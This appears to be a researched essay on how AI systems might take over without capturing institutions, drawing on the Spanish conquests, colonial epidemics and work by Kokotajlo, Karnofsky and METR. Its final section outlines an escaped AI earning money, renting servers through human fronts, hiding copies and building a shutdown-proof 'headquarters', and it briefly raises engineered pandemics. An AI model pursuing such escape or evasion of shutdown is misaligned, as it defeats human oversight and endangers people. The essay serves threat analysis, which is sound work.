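# AI takeover without capturing existing institutions

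## What would it mean for an AI to prevail without capturing institutions?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. In some scenarios, AIs take control of governments, armies and large companies and rule through them. In others, AIs prevail without capturing these institutions, by building their own economy, killing people with engineered disease, or doing the work of human institutions so much better that nothing important depends on those institutions any longer. Spreading power so widely that nobody can seize it all at once is an obvious defence against the first kind of takeover, but it may be much less effective against an AI that does not need to seize anything.

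Some writers on AI have used the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a historical comparison. A few hundred men brought down two empires within about fifteen years, while some peoples without a central government held out for generations.

### How Spain took two empires

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec Empire, which the Mexica people ruled from the island city of Tenochtitlan, had several million inhabitants. Cortés learned through interpreters that many of them bitterly resented Aztec rule, and he allied with the kingdom of Tlaxcala. By November he was marching on the capital with a few hundred Spaniards and some six thousand indigenous warriors, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The emperor, Moctezuma II, let him in. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage and governed through him for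 some months.

The arrangement broke down in 1520. Spanish soldiers massacred nobles at a festival, the city revolted, Moctezuma died during the fighting, and the Spaniards escaped with heavy losses. When Cortés attacked again in May 1521, he had roughly a thousand Spaniards and, by Macmillan's figures, seventy-five thousand native allies. Smallpox had devastated the besieged city, which fell late that summer. Holding the emperor had given Cortés a few months of indirect rule, but he needed a large indigenous army to complete the conquest.

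Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168, when he reached Inca territory in 1532. The Inca state governed its regions, provinces and districts through officials and a road network. An epidemic and a war over the succession had just weakened it. The winner of that war, Atahualpa, agreed to meet the Spaniards, who ambushed and captured him. His subjects kept obeying his orders while his captors collected an enormous ransom in gold. In 1533 the Spaniards executed him, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies, and began to rule through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and started a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco.

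In both places the conquerors gained a working system of command. Arias and Girod (2012), in *Indigenous Origins of Colonial Institutions*, describe how Cortés put Spaniards at the top of the Aztec hierarchy and left most of the rest in place under new names. One of the renamed institutions was the *encomienda*, which gave its holder the right to tribute and labour from a particular population. They explain this with a simple bargaining model, in which a colonist who wants labour can work through the local leader or replace him. Replacing him preserves most of the output if his authority rests on tribute collectors and settled farmers, but loses much of it if his authority rests on kinship or personal reputation.

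Arias and Girod compared 444 territories across the Americas. Moving from low to high indigenous hierarchy made assigned labour, such as the encomienda, 37 percent more likely and free labour 40 percent less likely. These figures describe how colonists organized work after a conquest, so they help explain why a hierarchy was worth capturing but are only indirect evidence of how hard the conquest was.

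Macmillan's chapter also treats the organized, urban empires as easier to conquer as a unit than the fragmented Maya, some of whom stayed independent until the end of the seventeenth century. In *Empire and Imperialism*, Susan Elizabeth Ramirez calls the early victories over the two centralized empires relatively easy, but she notes that the Mexica empire was a loose confederation of city-states that paid tribute to an elite in Tenochtitlan. Unlike the Incas, the Mexica did not impose their language or gods on the people they ruled. The empire's looseness probably helped Cortés, who found a centre worth seizing and, around it, discontented cities that could lend him warriors.

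### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo brought this history into the debate about AI in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. He was arguing against the claim that a dangerous AI would need something like godlike technology to take over the world. According to this claim, the AI would presumably start out in a laboratory with little money and no army, so it would need such technology to become stronger than everyone else combined.

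Kokotajlo offered the conquistadors as counterexamples. They commanded a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves; Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. They had better technology than their opponents, but Kokotajlo thought the advantage was not overwhelming. He credited the rest of their success to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he attributed to experience. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home.

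Two such conquests might be luck, so Kokotajlo looked for a third from the same period and found that of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander. Between 1506 and 1513, Albuquerque carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and control its trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his opponents had more cannon.

Readers objected that smallpox and other Old World diseases had broken American societies, and that the invaders' skill explained little of their success. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had got a long way before smallpox reached Mexico, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success.

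Kokotajlo had written the essay from encyclopedia articles, and he published his predictions about what a proper history would show before reading one. In the follow-up, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he reported that Cortés had effectively ruled Mexico for several months before the epidemic. He judged that Cortés would still have had a better than one-in-ten chance of success without the epidemic, and possibly better than even. The exercise deserves some credit, but Kokotajlo graded his predictions himself, and his main source was a nineteenth-century narrative. One commenter pointed him to more recent historians, who put more weight on the local allies and doubt how much territory the Spaniards controlled in the early years.

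The disagreement over dates reflects a deeper one about how an epidemic weakens a state. If it only reduces the population, a force outnumbered a thousand to one is still outnumbered a hundred to one after nine tenths of its enemies have died, and its victory still needs explaining. If it also kills commanders and heirs and leaves nobody sure whom to obey, a much smaller loss of life might make the state vulnerable to an invader. Peru looks more like this second case, since the epidemic and the succession war came before Pizarro did. Mexico is harder to explain this way, because Cortés held the emperor captive before smallpox arrived.

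Albuquerque is a cleaner test because he won without the help of disease, as Imperial & Global Forum's review of Roger Crowley's *Conquerors* (2016) agrees. But he won only a set of ports. According to Resenha Crítica's review of *The First World Empire*, one contributor to the volume finds that whatever military advantage the Portuguese had in western India, it did not let them take and hold territory on a large scale. The political scientist Jason Sharman goes further, arguing that Europeans in Asia and Africa got on by deferring to strong local states, and that they dominated the sea largely because those states cared more about land, according to New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*.

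Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* supports Kokotajlo on one point. It argues that Europe's overseas expeditions lacked the innovations that transformed warfare inside Europe, so overwhelming military technology cannot explain their success. But Albuquerque's career shows only that a small force can take and keep key points against much larger opponents. It includes no case of such a force taking the large states themselves without an epidemic, which weakens the reply to the disease objection.

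The precedents have a more basic limit for an AI that bypasses institutions, because the conquerors depended on the people they conquered. Nearly all of Cortés's final army was indigenous, and the labour and tribute that made the conquest profitable came through indigenous hierarchies. Kokotajlo made this dependence the core of his theory in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, where he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next one. In his AI version, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. An AI following that path would depend on human organizations at every stage.

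### Capture, bypass and three ways to prevail

Institutional capture means gaining power by taking control of governments, armies, firms or networks that already command people and resources. A bypass route is a way of prevailing that does not depend on controlling them. An AI can deal with an institution without capturing it, for example by renting servers from a company or deceiving a laboratory into filling an order. An AI that seized an army and used it to clear the ground for its own factories would have captured an institution, even if it hardly needed the army afterwards, so a scenario can start with capture and end in bypass.

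Three bypass routes need separate treatment:

- AIs could build an economy and infrastructure of their own, with machines making more machines, until they no longer need human suppliers and people can no longer shut them down.
- They could remove people by biological means, for instance with an engineered pandemic.
- They could outcompete human institutions, so that firms and states hand over one task after another and human influence drains away without any moment of seizure.

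The definition of takeover also needs a test for "lasting", and Kokotajlo gave a usable one in his exchange with the commenter. He proposed that a people has been conquered once it no longer has a realistic opportunity to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. By this test, an AI takeover happens when people lose the ability to reverse it, which could be well before anyone notices a change in who governs.

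"Prevailing" can itself mean ruling people, removing them or making them irrelevant, and these call for different means.

Ruling people requires their obedience. Spain wanted tribute and labour from central Mexico, so it needed the existing chiefs, tribute lists and labour drafts to keep working. In parts of the north, where hunters and gatherers had no such institutions, it got peace only by negotiating, with offers of food, clothing and land. An AI that wanted billions of people to work for it, or just to stay quiet, would face the same choice between taking over a chain of command and spending resources to create one.

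Removing a population does not require its obedience. Kokotajlo doubted that smallpox had won Mexico for Cortés, but he thought that disease later had a much more direct effect, by shrinking native populations until they could not compete with incoming settlers. His example was the east coast of North America. Settlers who wanted land and brought their own labour had little reason to hold an emperor hostage. But they had to be able to live without the people they displaced, which an AI that still relied on human technicians for its electricity could not do.

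To make people irrelevant, a newcomer needs a substitute for what they provided. Arias and Girod describe territories with rich minerals but little indigenous hierarchy. Colonists there often brought in enslaved Africans, who found it harder to escape because they did not know the country. The local population could survive unconquered and still have no leverage over the mines, which no longer depended on its labour.

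One outcome can also make another easier. After the conquest of Mexico, the Spanish Crown at first governed through institutions it had captured, granting encomiendas to local elites who served as middlemen. Garfias and Sellars studied the shift to direct rule in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and found that a rapid fall in the population made it easier for the Crown to do without these elites, because revolt was less likely and the elites had less reason to resist.

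### What centralization can refer to

People who call a society centralized may mean any of three things.

"Centralized" may mean that a few people make the decisions that others follow. Peru under Atahualpa was centralized in this sense, which is why one ambush could do so much damage.

Prevailing without capturing institutions may mean controlling physical infrastructure. No emperor ruled the Indian Ocean, but its trade passed through a limited number of strategic ports, so Albuquerque could go after that trade without taking any ruler's throne. Data centres, chip factories and power grids raise the same issue now, since dozens of independent governments may depend on a handful of sites.

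Or they may mean the ability to organize a response, which involves noticing a threat, agreeing what to do about it and acting together. A society can keep this ability after losing its ruler, as the people of Tenochtitlan showed when they drove the Spaniards out after their emperor had become a hostage. A society with a strong ruler can also lack it. Atahualpa commanded large armies, but by Kokotajlo's account the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, and they let Pizarro through all their defences to meet the emperor.

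If an AI can prevail without capturing any centre, there is a fairly direct argument that centralized decision-making stops mattering, because having no single ruler only protects a society from attackers that want to capture one. The argument is less simple for centralized infrastructure and means of response. An AI building its own economy might still depend on a few factories that people could shut down, in which case concentrated infrastructure would help humanity. A population with no common means of response could be an easy target for a pathogen, even if it is hard to rule.

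## Did epidemics defeat American peoples whom Spain had not reached?

According to one well-known account of the colonization of the Americas, European diseases were the main cause of the American peoples' defeat. Smallpox and measles spread from village to village faster than soldiers could march, and whole peoples collapsed before they had seen a European. If this account is right, being hard to rule did not protect those peoples, and the epidemics are a precedent for defeating a society without capturing any of its institutions.

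The evidence of the past two decades mostly suggests that epidemics did not defeat peoples whom Spain had not reached. In the places archaeologists have studied most closely, the great population losses came generations after first contact, once Europeans had settled nearby. There are exceptions, including an epidemic that may have helped bring down the Inca Empire.

### The case for epidemics running ahead

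The anthropologist Henry Dobyns presented the best-known version of this idea in his 1983 book *Their Number Become Thinned*. He argued that the smallpox that struck Mexico in 1520 crossed much of North America within a few years, far ahead of any European, and that other diseases later did the same. The historian Woodrow Borah had made a similar claim in 1962, that the Americas and the Pacific had received within a few decades every disease that could spread there (quoted in Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith, 2024, *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam*).

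Dobyns's view greatly affects estimates of how many people lived in the Americas before Columbus. Europeans seldom counted a people until long after first contact, and if epidemics had spread ahead of them, they were counting survivors. In 1966 Dobyns had proposed estimating a people's original population by multiplying its lowest known population by 20 or 25, so a people that fell to 1,000 would have originally numbered 20,000 or 25,000. The method applies a rate of loss from well-documented places to places where nobody recorded the deaths, so it works only if disease had much the same effect everywhere.

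Researchers disagree about why so many people died. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes two hypotheses. Supporters of the "virgin soil" hypothesis, which is more widely accepted, hold that Indigenous Americans were unusually susceptible because their ancestors had never lived with these diseases. Supporters of the "Black Legend" hypothesis think disease was one cause among several, along with war, killings, poor sanitation and falling birth rates. Both sides agree that disease killed a great many people. A virus can spread without colonists, so susceptible peoples beyond the frontier could still have been infected. But forced labour requires colonists, and if the worst epidemics became so deadly only in combination with forced labour and hunger, peoples whom Spain had not reached should have escaped the worst of them.

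### Evidence from New Mexico and California

If Dobyns was right, settlements beyond the colonial frontier should have emptied during the sixteenth century. *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States* (Liebmann, Farella and colleagues, 2016) tested this in the Jemez Province of northern New Mexico, where a Pueblo people lived in large villages among pine forests. Spaniards first came to the region around 1540, but Franciscan priests did not set up missions among the Jemez until the 1620s. For some eighty years, then, an epidemic could have arrived without colonists.

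The researchers mapped 18 ruined villages with lidar, which uses laser pulses to measure the ground through tree cover. According to Scienceline (2016), they calculated the volume of rubble at each site, then used it to estimate the floor space of the original buildings and how many people the villages could hold. They assumed that residents filled 50 to 80 percent of that space, which gave a population of 5,000 to 8,000 before the Spaniards came.

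To find out when people left, the team's tree-ring specialists dated the trees growing on the ruins. Trees do not take root in rooms and plazas that are in use, so the residents had left by the date of the oldest tree's innermost ring. Harvard Gazette's *New World devastation* reports that tree growth increased sharply between 1630 and 1650. Forest fires changed as well. *Multiscale perspectives of fire, climate and humans in western North America* (Swetnam, Farella and colleagues, 2016) compared fire scars on 1,377 trees across the Jemez Mountains and found few widespread fires before 1680. It attributes this to the villagers, whose farming and wood-gathering had broken up the fuel that a large fire needs.

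Liebmann and colleagues combined these dates with historical records and concluded that the Jemez population stayed roughly stable through the sixteenth century, then fell by 87 percent, from about 6,500 people to fewer than 900.

Accounts of the study differ on when the fall ended. Liebmann told the Harvard Gazette that it took place between 1620 and 1680, while SMU, the university of one of his co-authors, dates the figure of fewer than 900 to the 1690s. The Pueblo peoples rose against Spain in 1680 and Spain reconquered them in the 1690s, so the later figure may include losses from war and flight. Nor can we tell from the trees whether the villagers died or moved, and missionaries often gathered scattered people into mission towns. But these doubts all concern events after 1620, so they are not evidence of a catastrophe in the 1520s or 1540s.

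The Southwest was one of the first parts of the future United States to meet Europeans, and it had not collapsed by 1610, so Liebmann thought it hard to argue that any other part of North America had. That conclusion seems too strong for evidence from a single province. At some sites elsewhere on the continent, archaeologists have found that houses and settlements shrank after the first contact with Europeans but before any colonists settled nearby.

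The gap was even longer in California, where Spanish ships explored the coast in 1542 but Spain began to settle only in 1769. Some researchers had suggested that the region lost much of its population in between, and that wildlife was plentiful in the eighteenth century because it had recovered during two centuries of lighter hunting. Jones, Schwitalla and colleagues (2021), in *Historic and bioarchaeological evidence supports late onset of post-Columbian epidemics*, looked for signs of this loss in the ages at which people had died. In ordinary times, most people who die are infants or old, but a severe epidemic also kills many older children and young adults.

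They used data on 10,256 prehistoric skeletons and 23,459 deaths in mission registers, dating from about 3050 BC to AD 1870, to build life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. The pattern of deaths by age resembled that of a plague only from about 1770, when permanent settlements and missions began. They attribute this to new diseases combined with the disruption of Indigenous life under the missions.

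The registers begin with the missions, so the only evidence against earlier epidemics comes from skeletons. An epidemic that left too few survivors to bury the dead might be hard to detect in a collection of skeletons.

### Epidemic dates and missing graves

Evidence from single regions cannot settle a claim about a continent, so Eric Jones (2014), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Old World Diseases in North America, A.D. 1519–1807*, compiled the dates and places of disease events across North America. He applied a Mantel test, which checks whether pairs of events that are close together on the map are also close together in time more often than chance would produce. To estimate how fast disease moved within regions, he used kriging, which estimates values between measured points on a map.

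Jones found that the events' dates and locations were closely correlated. The events formed clusters, and he concluded that individual outbreaks struck local populations and did not spread more than about 300 kilometres until the late seventeenth century. The speed of spread varied by region, which he thought might reflect where people lived and the landscape between them.

A single epidemic spreading slowly across the continent would also produce some correlation between place and date, so the Mantel test alone does not rule out long-distance spread. But if smallpox crossed North America in a few years, as Dobyns proposed, dates from the 1520s should appear at sites thousands of kilometres apart.

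A defender of Dobyns could reply that the earliest and most distant outbreaks are the least likely to have left any trace. A 2026 review by Alex Garcia-Putnam and colleagues, described in Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas*, gives this reply some support. They examined written and archaeological records from the Great Plains, the Pacific Northwest, Mexico, Panama and Peru, and found no mass grave from the colonial period, and no burial that departed from local custom, that anyone has attributed to smallpox.

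This is odd, because written accounts describe mass death in several of these places. In Panama, the Spanish governor Pedrarias Dávila reported that smallpox had destroyed most of the native populations. Garcia-Putnam and colleagues suggest that archaeologists may not have found the graves yet, that too few people may have survived to dig them, or that Christian burial rules may have changed how communities treated their dead. They propose searching bones and teeth for the virus's DNA. They are more likely to find it in Peru and the Pacific Northwest than in the acidic soils of Panama, but the test destroys the sample and needs the consent of descendant communities.

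If smallpox left no recognizable graves where witnesses described it, the absence of graves beyond the frontier is weak evidence that it never spread there. The finding therefore weakens part of the case against Dobyns. It also casts some doubt on the California results, which depend on buried remains, but not on the Jemez results, because Liebmann and colleagues relied on when people lived in the villages.

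### Two epidemics that may have outrun the Spaniards

Huayna Capac, who ruled the Inca Empire at its greatest extent, died in the north of the empire in the mid-1520s, some years before Pizarro's ambush at Cajamarca. Several colonial chroniclers blamed an epidemic that also killed his chosen heir. Two of his other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, then fought the war that divided the empire. The chroniclers wrote decades later and described the illness in different ways, and historians still dispute whether it was smallpox, or a European disease at all. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* nevertheless states as fact that smallpox reached the Incas before the Spaniards did.

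An infection could have spread south from the Spaniards, who by then had lived in Panama for more than a decade and were exploring the Pacific coast by ship. It would also have spread more easily in the Andes than in most of North America, because the empire had roads, large armies on the move and many people living close together. A disease may have reached the emperor through the network he used to govern distant provinces.

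The evidence for the smallpox epidemic of the early 1780s is much firmer. It spread north from Mexico through New Mexico to the Great Plains, and within about two years it was killing people around the fur-trading posts near Hudson Bay. The trader David Thompson later recorded the story of an old man who had joined an attack on an enemy camp on the northern Plains. The attackers found everyone in the tents dead or dying, and they carried the disease home. On the Northwest coast, European sailors in the following decade saw pockmarked people and deserted villages. Scholars disagree about whether smallpox arrived there overland from the Plains or by ship.

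Many of these victims lived far beyond Spanish authority, but Spanish trade goods still reached them. Horses descended from Spanish herds had spread across the Plains through trade and raiding, and riders now connected peoples who had previously had contact only through a series of neighbours. Smallpox spread along the same routes. This fits Eric Jones's finding that outbreaks began to travel long distances only in the late seventeenth century.

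### What lets a disease travel

Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith studied the problem in a simple setting, a ship at sea. An infection has to keep spreading to new people on board, and if it runs out of them before the voyage ends, it never reaches land.

Their model divides the people aboard into the susceptible, the exposed (infected but not yet infectious), the infectious and the recovered. The disease survives as long as anyone is exposed or infectious. Chance matters a great deal in such a small population, so they simulated each voyage many times with random outcomes.

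How long an infection lasts aboard a ship depends heavily on R0, the average number of people whom one patient would infect if nobody had immunity. The first hypothetical case was a virus with five days of incubation and five days of infectiousness, on a ship of 100 people with no immunity. When R0 was below about 0.8, the infection usually ended with the first patient, after about ten days. When it was above about 5, the virus spread quickly and ran out of people to infect in 35 to 55 days. Outbreaks typically lasted longest at an R0 of around 2, because the infection could pass slowly from one person to the next, though many also died out early by chance. A highly contagious disease was therefore the most likely to survive a voyage of up to about a month, while a moderately contagious one was more likely to survive a voyage of 40 days or more.

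Immunity reduces the number of people whom each patient infects. If S people out of N are susceptible, the effective number is

R = R0 × S/N

and the outbreak tends to grow only when R is above 1. With an R0 of 5, that happens when more than a fifth of the people aboard are susceptible.

Crowding has the opposite effect. For real voyages, Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith assumed that R0 rose with the square root of the number of people aboard, so it was twice as high on a ship with 400 people as on one with 100. They also accounted for how long each illness lasts. Smallpox has an incubation period of about 12 days and an infectious period of 17 or 18 days, so one person could carry it for about a month. For influenza, the two periods total five days.

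The table gives their estimates of the chance that a disease was still aboard on arrival, assuming that one person was infected at departure and that 5 percent of those aboard were susceptible.

| Voyage | Days | People | Measles | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Santa María*, Columbus's ship, 1492 | 35 | 41 | 24% | 24% |
| *Matthew*, John Cabot's ship, 1497 | 54 | 20 | 2% | 4% |
| *Diana*, slave ship, West Africa to Curaçao | 41 | 443 | 67% | 35% |
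| *Iowa*, Hong Kong to San Francisco, 1852 | 54 | 377 | 61% | 22% |
| *America*, convict ship, Britain to Australia | 180 | 175 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

For influenza, the chance was below 0.1 percent on every voyage. The *Iowa*'s passengers made a great difference. The *Catalpa* took about as long to sail from Hong Kong in the same year, but it carried goods and only one passenger, so an infection would have had almost nobody to spread to.

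A critic objected that the model contradicted historical evidence of early epidemics. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024), in *Reply to Uzoigwe*, answered that smallpox and measles certainly crossed the Atlantic in the sixteenth century and that their estimates allow for it. If each infected ship had a one-in-four chance of bringing the disease ashore, the chance that at least one of four such ships did so would be about 68 percent. Yet the historian John McNeill said in *How Disease Really Spread in the Americas* (Nautilus, 2024) that the Americas had no big smallpox outbreak until 1518 and no measles outbreak until 1531–32. The delay suggests that few early ships left port with an infected person aboard.

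The percentages are unreliable because nobody knows how intensely disease spread on these ships or what share of the passengers had immunity, and the comparison with actual outbreaks aboard uses only two voyages, both from the 1850s. The general pattern is more reliable, since larger groups and shorter journeys helped an infection survive under a wide range of assumptions.

Much of this applies on land too. In a village, an infection soon runs out of people to infect, and it survives only if somebody carries it to the next village in time. Eighteenth-century Boston went decades between smallpox outbreaks, while London, which was far larger, had cases every year. In 1520 smallpox took five months to get from Mexico's coast to Tenochtitlan, even though the country between them was densely settled. Spreading from there to New England would have been much harder, because the people carrying it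 had no horses and would have had to cross long stretches of thinly populated land.

Colonization brought the travel that epidemics had lacked to spread. Smallpox first swept the North American Southeast in the 1690s, and historians link that epidemic to the English trade in Indigenous slaves, which sent raiders, captives and refugees across the region. *Excess Mortality and Social Vulnerabilities During the 1742–1743 Plague Epidemic* describes repeated outbreaks in towns along the main trade road between Buenos Aires and Lima. Missions gathered scattered people to live, work and worship together, often with poor food.

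Peoples who stayed isolated could escape an epidemic disease for centuries. *Historia de las epidemias de sarampión en Colombia* (Amaya-Castellanos, Ortega and Idrovo, 2025) dates the first measles epidemic among the Hitnü of Colombia to 1964, more than four centuries after the disease reached the Americas.

### What the epidemics achieved politically

In central Mexico, many of the deaths came after Spain had taken power. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the first smallpox epidemic killed 5 to 8 million people. It attributes another 7 to 17 million deaths to two later epidemics, which began in 1545 and 1576 and which people at the time called *cocoliztli*, a Nahuatl word for pestilence. These ranges are wide, and sources disagree. Smithsonian magazine puts smallpox deaths in the Americas at 3 to 4 million.

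The cause of the later epidemics is also uncertain. Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that they were native fevers, which rodents carried and extreme drought made worse. If so, Mexico's worst epidemics after the conquest did not come from Europe. According to *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*, the pathogen remains unknown. Whatever the cause, the epidemics struck people whom Spain already governed. They eased the Crown's shift to direct rule but killed workers and taxpayers on whom it depended.

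Epidemics did not give Spain control over peoples it had no hold on already. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no king or capital. They lived in local communities under their own leaders and chose war leaders when needed, so capturing or bribing one chief gave the Spaniards no power over the others. Spaniards under Governor Pedro de Valdivia invaded Mapuche land around 1550, and the Mapuche killed him in 1553. Epidemics killed many Mapuche in the 1550s and 1560s, but the war went on. In 1598 the Mapuche rose up and killed another governor, and they then drove the Spaniards out of nearly all the Spanish settlements south of the Biobío River. Spain recognized Mapuche independence there in a treaty of 1641, and the region stayed outside state control until the Chilean army occupied it in the second half of the nineteenth century.

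The Mapuche's lack of a central government does not fully explain why Spain failed to conquer them, because they also learned to fight on horseback and Spain had richer provinces to send its soldiers to. But their history is hard to reconcile with the idea that disease alone could defeat a people without a central government.

Spain had a similar experience in northern Mexico. After prospectors found silver at Zacatecas in 1546, the nomadic peoples whom the Spaniards called Chichimecas attacked the roads to the mines for about forty years. The epidemic of 1576 struck in the middle of this war but did not bring Spain victory. It also killed settled people further south, on whom the Spaniards relied for labour and auxiliary troops. The Spaniards eventually had to buy peace.

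The Jemez are perhaps the most surprising case. According to Liebmann's dating, they had lost nearly nine tenths of their people by 1680. That year they joined the other Pueblo peoples in a revolt that expelled the Spaniards from New Mexico for twelve years. Despite their losses and the lack of a common ruler, the villages could still agree on a plan and carry it out together.

Other survivors moved away. Smithsonian magazine reports that the oral histories of the Guna of Panama include epidemics among the reasons they left the mainland for the islands off the Caribbean coast.

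### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The colonial epidemics show that harm can come before conquest. They killed people on the Plains whom no Spanish official had tried to govern, and they may have killed an emperor before the invaders met his army. Disease could do terrible harm to a society without a central authority because it didn't have to capture one to spread.

To make people obey, Spain still needed soldiers, allies and local leaders after the epidemics had passed, and some peoples that had suffered very heavy losses could still refuse. The comparison therefore gives little support to scenarios in which an AI uses disease to make people submit. It also gives less support than the death rates suggest to scenarios in which an AI only wants people gone, because the Jemez lost nearly 90 percent of their population and still had enough people to take part in a successful revolt.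 Epidemics did help to destroy some smaller groups, usually alongside war, enslavement and hunger.

The Spaniards also never controlled the diseases they brought, and later epidemics ruined the tribute system they had taken over. An attacker who designed a pathogen and chose when and where to release it would not face quite the same limits.

The Jemez probably avoided the new diseases before the 1620s because they had few visitors from infected places, not because they lacked a common ruler. Their protection ended when missionaries came to live among them. The Mapuche did catch the diseases, but their political structure made them difficult to govern afterwards. Dividing power among many independent governments might give people today some of the Mapuche's advantage, but it would not give them the isolation of the Jemez, since people and goods now cross every border within a day.

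## Could AIs build an economy of their own inside the human one?

AIs that escaped human control would depend on the people around them, at least at first, as the Spaniards did in the Americas, but they might not have to conquer anyone to get what they needed. An AI with money could buy computing power, electricity and labour like any other customer, perhaps without the sellers knowing that it was an AI.

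Nobody has found AIs building their own economy on any significant scale. In tests, current AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) can do many of the separate jobs involved. They are much worse at hiding a large operation, or at keeping one going while people try to shut it down.

### From a first payment to a growing business

The route starts with an AI running somewhere its developer does not control, or doing secret work on the developer's own computers. The AI then needs an income, which it could earn by doing legitimate work such as programming, by trading on financial markets, or by committing fraud. It uses the money to rent servers and run more copies of itself, which earn more money.

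Some jobs require physical work, a person's signature or a face-to-face meeting, so the AI would also pay or persuade people to act for it. A few may know they are working for an AI, while others may think they have an ordinary remote employer. Because the law does not recognize an AI as an owner, people or companies would have to hold its bank accounts, leases and machines.

How fast such a business grows depends on what a copy earns, what it costs to run, and how often somebody shuts copies down. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a copy costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $1,200, and that the AIs spend all their profit on new copies. A hundred copies become 120 in a month, and the number doubles about every four months. But if banks, server companies and police together close down a fifth of the copies each month, the 120 fall to 96 and the business shrinks. If g is the monthly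 rate of profit and d is the share of copies lost, each month multiplies the number of copies by

(1 + g) × (1 − d)

and the business grows only if the result is above 1. At a profit of 20 percent, it can survive monthly losses of up to about 17 percent. People trying to stop it would therefore not have to find every copy, as long as they found copies faster than the profits could replace them.

Competition would hold down the rogue copies' profits. Once customers can legally rent an equally good AI, they can get the same work for little more than the cost of the computing power. The rogue copies would have to match that price while also paying for secrecy and human helpers. They would do better if they were more capable than anything on the market, or if they turned to crime, where legitimate companies do not compete.

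### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known version of the argument in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a single AI far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky argued that AIs no more capable than people could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He set aside the question of why they would want to.

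To estimate how many there might be, he used a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which forecasts when AI might match human abilities from the computing power this might take. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then provide

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

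of work, or about 300 million years. So whoever had trained the system could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and do research on running more copies on the hardware they had.

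Karnofsky's estimate assumes that the AI can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, that it takes far less computing power to run than to train, and that it arrives around 2036. He assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. The number of copies falls in proportion as that figure rises, so if a copy needed ten times as much, the computing power used for training could run only about 30 million. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions taken together would give a higher number than his, because they also imply a much larger training run.

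Who owns the computers matters more for AIs trying to escape human control. A developer could run the several hundred million copies, but it could also switch off the machines they run on. Karnofsky accepts that if people realized what was happening, they could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. He therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment, safe from shutdown.

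He suggests several ways the AIs could get a headquarters. Human allies could rent servers and buy property with money the AIs had earned, so that the headquarters would officially belong to people. The AIs might instead hide inside a company's own data centre while appearing to do the company's work. If they already operated drones and other weapons, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

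The first two routes bypass existing institutions. The deal with a government could too, but Karnofsky also mentions threatening political leaders and chief executives into cooperating, which is close to institutional capture. His argument does not depend on such threats, but they suggest that AIs able to bypass institutions might still find it useful to control a few.

The headquarters could grow by making money and buying more property. It might also acquire enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack some small countries. When the headquarters was ready to attack, AIs working elsewhere in the economy could join in.

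Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AIs, so no single group can overpower the rest. He answers that this balance will not help if the AIs coordinate against people, because the outcome will then depend on the total resources of AIs compared with those of humans. His answer is sound if they do coordinate, but that is a large assumption. Several hundred million copies would not form a single side if AIs from different developers had different goals, or if some of them reported the others.

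Restricting AI might not remove the danger. If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's computers, the rest would be what Karnofsky, quoting the researcher Carl Shulman, calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI would find plenty of hardware to rent and few other AIs competing for work. A rogue AI might find it harder to earn money in a world full of legal AIs, because of the competition described above.

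### METR on rogue replication

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, analysed a version of this route that starts from much less. In this version, called rogue replication, AI agents outside human control copy themselves and acquire the money and computing power to run the copies. In METR's analysis, a capable model first gets out of its developer's control, for example through theft. The copies then earn money, obtain computing power and grow in number, until they can survive a deliberate effort by the authorities to shut them down.

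METR found no decisive barrier at any stage, but a chain of events can be unlikely even if no single step is impossible. The authors disagreed about whether the agents would ever reach a dangerous scale. An agent might earn enough to keep itself running and still lose ground to legitimate companies, which would have far more chips and no need to hide.

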